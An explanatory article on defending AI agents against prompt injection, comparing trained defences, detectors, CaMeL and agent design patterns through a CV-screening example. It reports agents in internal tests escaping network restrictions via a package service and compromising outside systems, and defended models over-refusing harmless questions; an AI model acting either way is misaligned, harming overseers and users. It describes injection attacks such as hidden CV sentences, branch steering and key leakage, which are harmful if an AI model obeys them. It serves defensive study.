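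Reducing attention to outside text hurts performance when a task depends on that text. In AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents have to change their plans based on what they find, the Llama model completed 33.7% of tasks without the multipliers and 18.3% with them. GPT-OSS-20B also warned the user about fewer injected emails with the multipliers, 3% instead of 11%. ASIDE did even worse in Shilov and colleagues' tests, leaving GPT-OSS-20B almost unable to call tools. However, they had adapted ASIDE to that model themselves, and its inventors might have adapted it better.

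### Detectors

A detector can be added to a model that the developer cannot retrain, but false alarms limit its use. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran five text detectors on harmless prompts. The best, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, wrongly flagged 7.4% of the prompts, and the two worst flagged about 65%.

Suppose Prompt Guard 2 had the same error rate on CVs and caught 95% of injections, and that one CV in a hundred contained an injection. Out of 10,000 CVs, it would flag 95 of the 100 with injections and about 733 of the 9,900 without. Only about one flagged CV in nine would contain an injection, and a recruiter who automatically rejected flagged CVs would turn away hundreds of honest candidates.

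Detectors that read a model's internal activations can use more than the words, because the activations also reflect role tags and context. They depend heavily on their training examples. One attention-based detector was nearly perfect on short texts but did little better than chance on agents' tool results until Kawasaki and Lee retrained it on examples from agents. Anthropic's probes made attacks on its models less successful in most tests but did not stop them all.

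### What trained defences learn

In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether trained defences also react to superficial features. They put two harmless questions from standard exams for AI models in the same prompt and scored the answers separately. Both questions are legitimate, so a model that refuses the second but not the first is reacting to the question's position. They compared undefended Llama 3 and Mistral models with versions trained by StruQ and by the original SecAlign. These are the results for 1,204 general-knowledge questions.

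| Model | Refused, asked first | Refused, asked second | Correct, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The defended models usually answered a question when it came first but often refused when it came second. When a prompt contained five questions, the version of Mistral trained with StruQ was steadily less likely to respond to later ones. The Meta-SecAlign paper had reported the same shortcut in agents.

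Li and colleagues also report that words common in attacks, such as "override", trigger refusals. When they removed such words from 113 harmless prompts, the share flagged by Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, fell from 58.5% to 47.7%, and the share flagged by ProtectAI's detector fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. Their headline figure, an increase of up to 50 percentage points, compares Lakera Guard's 58.5% with its 9.1% rate on a different set of ordinary harmless prompts. The words themselves account for only about 11 points of that difference.

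Li and colleagues write that trained models also show jumps of 40 to 50 points, but they measured much smaller effects. Three of the four defended models refused 6 to 14 more of the 113 prompts than their undefended versions did (5 to 12 percentage points). The fourth refused none. SecAlign's training data may explain why position mattered so much more than vocabulary. All of its simulated injections came at the end, and nine in ten were plain requests like the penguin question, with no typical attack words.

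A third claim, that the defences make models worse on unfamiliar topics, has less support. The defended models lost accuracy on the exam questions, but Li and colleagues did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. The defended Llama also gave shorter answers, and less reasoning could lower its accuracy on any topic.

Li and colleagues did not test Meta-SecAlign, which varies the position of the injection. Shilov and colleagues tested it and found a related fault. Researchers often test a model by showing it a few solved examples before the real question. With one example, the undefended Llama solved 93.7% of school mathematics problems, while Meta-SecAlign solved 2.0% and often answered an example instead of the question. On a harder exam with five examples, the undefended model scored 56.3% and Meta-SecAlign scored 16.1%.

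These results conflict with those of Meta-SecAlign's developers, who reported 67.6% on the same exam with five examples, compared with 67.7% for the undefended model. The undefended scores also differ between the two papers, so the researchers probably laid out the examples differently. If a change of layout can cause such a large drop, the model is still relying on features of the prompt unrelated to who wrote it.

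The attention multipliers largely avoided this fault, although Shilov and colleagues trained them on similar data. The comparison favours the multipliers, because every word in these tests came from a trusted source. When all the text has the same label, the multipliers cancel out and the model works exactly as before. Real prompts also contain formatting tokens with their own label, so the multipliers don't cancel out completely, but they could do little damage in these tests.

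### Familiar attacks or the source of text?

A model can ignore an instruction in a CV because it resembles the injections from training, or because it comes from the CV and not from the recruiter. Both rules give the same result in most tests. To find out which one a model follows, a researcher has to keep the wording fixed and change the source, or make a legitimate request look like an attack. A model that recognises sources would carry out the recruiter's request even if it looked like an attack, and would ignore an instruction in the CV even if it looked ordinary.

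ASIDE is the clearest evidence that models can learn to use the source of a piece of text. Its training contained no simulated attacks to memorise, and its separation score improved on a test that moves the same request between instructions and data. SecPO's results suggest that training on attacks can also teach something general. The defended Qwen model, trained only on text, resisted every injection written into an image, even with 1,600 attempts for each. The same attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. In AgentDyn, where an agent has to use what it finds in tool results, the SecPO model completed 43 of 60 tasks, as many as the undefended model, so it had not simply learned to ignore outside text.

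The refusals in Li and colleagues' study are examples of the other rule, with position serving as the sign of an attack. Guo and colleagues' experiment without the harmless lookalikes supports the same conclusion. Training seems to teach a mixture of the two rules, and the balance depends on whether the training data contains cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Developers can add such cases once they know about a shortcut, but they did not notice the harm from end-of-data injections until they tested larger models and agents.

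None of these methods determines which sources deserve trust. If the application labels a stranger's email as trusted, even a model that recognises the label perfectly will follow the instructions in it.

### Can the problem be solved inside the model?

In December 2025, the NCSC and OpenAI said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Measured attack success rates then fell steeply during 2026, for example between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests. Chen and colleagues say in *SecPO* that their results weaken the view that "you cannot rely on a model to be secure". They do not think the problem is effectively solved, though they say recent posts about progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may have given the impression that it is.

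David C of the NCSC argues that it will always be possible to confuse a language model, because it has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. The lack of a boundary explains why nobody can currently guarantee that a model will ignore an injection, but it doesn't imply that the success rate must stay above any particular level. A failure that occurs once in a billion attempts would matter little to most users. ASIDE and the attention multipliers also weaken one of the argument's premises, because they give the network a record of each token's source that an attacker cannot forge. But training still determines how the network uses that record, so the network could still misuse it.

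OpenAI compares injection to scams and social engineering, which people have never eliminated either. The comparison is strongest for false information. An invented licence in a CV, for example, could fool even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. The comparison is a good reason to expect some manipulation to continue, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to ignore commands in a CV.

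The lower success rates show that training can make models much harder to attack, and SecPO did this with little loss of ability on standard tests. But they cannot show how a model will respond to an attack that nobody has tried. For example, attacks on Meta-SecAlign had low success rates until researchers used stronger adaptive ones. Shilov and colleagues accept that no finite set of tests can establish security, including that of their own defence.

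A lower success rate still helps if it makes attacks too expensive. Chen and colleagues found that SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90, counting only the cases where the attacker succeeded. That increase could deter someone who wants to plant a joke in a summary, but it would not deter someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars or who can use the same text against many agents.

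Low attack success rates can also hide a loss of usefulness. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 completed 42 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, one fewer than the much smaller undefended Qwen model and eight fewer than GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the shortfall to excessive refusals. A one-task difference doesn't show that Qwen is better, but a leading model would normally do far better than a small one.

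The two sides also mean different things by "solved". Chen and colleagues distinguish three goals: ignoring injected text, processing it as data without obeying it, and following an instruction in the data only when it is consistent with the user's request. They claim substantial progress on the first and think that existing methods for preparing training data could help with the second. They describe doing the third reliably as an open problem. The recruiter's assistant needs this third ability when the recruiter tells it to do what a colleague's email says and the email asks for the interview schedule.

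## What can be guaranteed if the model can still be misled?

A developer who assumes that the model will sometimes obey an injection can limit its actions so that obeying is less likely to have any effect. Training makes the model less likely to obey, but ordinary software can enforce these limits every time, so they can come with guarantees that no trained model offers. The guarantees cover what the system does, but not whether its answers are correct.

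### Privileges, sources and sinks

David C recommends the rule from Willison and Bista's exchange, that a model processing someone's text should hold only that person's privileges. Suppose the recruiter's assistant can read the calendar, open applicants' files and send email. A stranger can do none of these things, so the assistant should lose access to all three while it reads the stranger's message. If the context contains text from n people, the assistant keeps only the privileges that the recruiter and all of them share:

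allowed actions = P_recruiter ∩ P_1 ∩ … ∩ P_n

where P_i is the set of actions that person i may take.

This is stricter than the usual advice to give an assistant no more access than its user has. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes that advice among its best practices, but points out that a booking assistant with only its user's privileges can still obey an injection in a calendar entry that someone else wrote.

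The stricter rule is hard to apply to an assistant that reads a lot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that nobody can yet trace which inputs influenced a model's output, so the software has to assume that all of them did. Soon every value carries the label of every source, a problem known as label explosion, and an assistant that had read the whole inbox would have almost no privileges left.

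OpenAI uses a method from traditional security engineering called source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the stranger's case, the email is the source and the ability to send mail is the sink. Removing either one stops the attack. A recruiter can't remove the source because the assistant has to read messages from strangers. Most designs therefore restrict the sinks or the path from source to sink.

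### Checks on outgoing actions

According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to a third party. Loading a web page can be enough to do this, because the site's owner sees the full address the agent requested, including any private data in it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on these addresses. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of public web addresses, so an address in the index is unlikely to contain a secret from a conversation. The agent can load an address automatically if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the software prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user.

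OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites inadequate because many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. OpenAI says its check on addresses does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

A check like this only works if it covers every route out of the system. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran one network-testing command without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an injection in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak a developer's keys.

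The same paper discusses a failure that involved no outside attacker. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper argues that the restrictions were incomplete and that better ones could have held, in response to the objection that capable models will always find such gaps in containment. This is plausible, but the paper also acknowledges that complete restrictions are difficult to build around large, general-purpose services.

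### How CaMeL works

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an assistant into two models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes CaMeL as an improved version of the two-model idea.

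Suppose a recruitment agency emails the recruiter the address of the new chair of an interview panel. The recruiter asks the assistant to send that person the interview schedule. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
email = read_latest_email(sender="agency")
address = quarantined_model("Find the chair's address", email)
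schedule = read_file("interview schedule")
send_email(to=address, body=schedule)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter stores the address that the quarantined model returns without showing it to the planning model.

The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record where the value came from and who may read it. In this example, the address came from the agency's email, and only the company's staff may read the schedule. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, which is written as code. The policy here requires that an email's recipient be allowed to read everything in it.

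If the agency's email contains an instruction to open applicants' files, nothing happens, because the program has no line that opens them. An injection could make the quarantined model return an outsider's address. The policy would then stop the program from emailing the schedule to that address, because an outsider isn't allowed to read it.

Like a parameterised query, CaMeL fixes the operation before the untrusted text arrives, so the system's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. If the interpreter works correctly, the property holds even if an injection misleads the quarantined model.

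### The cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues cite the original results for CaMeL on the AgentDojo agent tasks. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended system.

Some tasks fail because the planning model has to write code that processes a tool's output before that output is available, so developers must describe each tool's output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, added these descriptions and tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. More capable models seem to handle planning in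 advance better, but they still complete considerably fewer tasks with CaMeL.

The researchers also measured security on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL. The set of attacks was fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. They used no data policies, so the test covered the fixed plans but not the checks on tags.

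All the attacks that still succeeded exploited communication between agents. When one agent included outside text in a message to another, the second agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Protecting each agent individually therefore does not necessarily protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the interpreter so that agents had to pass instructions and data separately. No attack in the test then succeeded, but the change lowered task completion in the professional benchmark by another 3.2 points on average.

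Fixed plans work much less well when an agent has to find out what to do as it goes along. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, whereas all 60 tasks in their own benchmark require this. On those 60 tasks, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack, three commercial models |
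|---|---|---|
| None | The model chooses each action as it goes | 52–60% |
| CaMeL | The model writes a fixed program first | 0% |
| Progent | Software checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates | 7–25% |
| DRIFT | The model plans first, and a validator can approve departures from the plan | 30–37% |

Some of the researchers had also developed DRIFT. The team told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which a real assistant could do when its plan no longer fitted the task. The three models date from 2024 and 2025. Even so, the results show that AgentDojo understates how much planning in advance would hinder an agent in less predictable work.

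None of these tests used an attacker who adapted to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that builds tools of this type, used a small open model to test Progent against an adaptive attack on the language model that writes its rules. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack on Progent and 25.8% without any defence. But Progent also reduced the share of completed tasks from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, and say its low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

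### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably secure with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and restricting them so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | Restriction | What injected text can still change |
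|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action the model picks, if the text is in the user's message |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | The content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system then combines the answers | The answer about that document |
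| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The first step, such as a database search |

Their examples include a CV-screening assistant. In the simplest design, one model reads all the CVs together, so a hidden sentence in one can praise its author and discredit the other candidates. Map-reduce gives each CV to a separate model, which returns a score or fills in fixed fields such as years of experience. The system then ranks the candidates using only these results. With n candidates, the score of candidate i is

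one model for all CVs: s_i = f(CV_1, …, CV_n)

map-reduce: s_i = f(CV_i)

so under map-reduce an injection can affect only its own candidate's score.

Suppose an employer can interview two candidates, and Ana, Ben and Carl deserve scores of 8, 7 and 3. Carl's CV contains an injection that raises his score to 10. Carl and Ana get the interviews, and Ben misses out even though his score is still 7. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this weakness and note, in discussing a similar design, that a very good-looking CV could also raise a candidate's rank. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a hidden sentence can raise the score without making any claim that the employer could check, as invented experience would.

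The guarantee also depends on how restricted the answers are. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing outside documentation to a strict format that, for example, limits function names to 30 characters. Willison wonders whether even a name that short could carry a harmful instruction.

### False values in permitted actions

Most of these patterns let untrusted text supply values for actions that the user has approved. In the CaMeL example, an injection could make the quarantined model return the wrong colleague's address, and the policy would still allow the email if that colleague has permission to read the schedule.

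Untrusted text can also determine which part of a plan runs. A recruiter's program might send an invitation if a CV shows five years' experience and a rejection if it does not. Both emails are in the plan, so a misleading CV can get the wrong one sent without adding any action. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are particularly exposed, because their next action often depends on what they see there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering and tests redundant checks as a defence. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes setting limits in advance on what each branch may do, such as which websites it may contact, and introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks. Such limits can block a dangerous branch, but they would not help the recruiter, who needs to be able to send both emails.

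Someone also has to write the policies. A rule against sharing sensitive data, for example, requires a definition of "sensitive" that software can apply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that when a language model translates such rules into code, nothing guarantees that the code matches what the user meant. The tags can also be wrong from the start. If the user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system will treat it as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers showed that private information can leak through a program's behaviour, even if no action openly sends it.

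Some tasks require the assistant to act on what a stranger writes, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if someone requests one by email. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem for designs like CaMeL, because nobody has worked out in general which of them can be made secure.

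### When the answer itself is wrong

Limits on the model's actions cannot protect the original CV scorer's verdict, because the application has to allow both "reject" and "interview". According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly said their design was not meant to prevent misleading text. The recruiter therefore needs evidence about the candidate that does not depend on the model's verdict.

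| Remedy | Effect on a hidden sentence | Effect on an invented licence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model extracts facts and ordinary code applies the job's criteria | A person can compare each fact with the CV | None | Many qualities do not fit into fixed fields |
| A second model scores the CV separately | The two scores may disagree | Usually none | The same text may mislead both models |
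| The employer checks with the body that issues licences | None, unless the sentence led the model to report a false licence | Exposes it | Covers only facts that someone else has recorded |
| The recruiter reads the CV without seeing the score | The recruiter's judgement does not depend on the model | Usually none | Takes time |

A second model helps less than it would if the two models' failures were independent, because attacks that get past a well-defended model often work on other models too, as the Gray Swan competition showed. If each model fell for 10% of injections and their failures were independent, 1% of injections would mislead both. If the second model instead fell for half of the injections that misled the first, 5% would mislead both.

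Asking the first model to quote the passage behind each fact makes its work easier to check. Ordinary code can confirm that the passage appears in the CV, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the fact. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people may ignore such references when checking them becomes tedious.

Human review is the most general remedy, but it is slow. Spending five minutes on each of 500 CVs would take almost 42 hours, while a shortlist of 20 would take an hour and 40 minutes. The shortlist is the best place to look for successful injections, because a doctored CV has to reach it to win an interview. The recruiter still has to judge each CV and not just approve its score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research showing that non-experts often rely too much on an algorithm's output, which is a reason to hide the score until the recruiter has formed an opinion.

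Reviewing only the shortlist works better with map-reduce. If the recruiter removes Carl's CV, Ben takes the second interview place, because the injection didn't affect his score. If one model had read all the CVs together, the injection could also have lowered Ben's score, and the recruiter might never have seen his CV.
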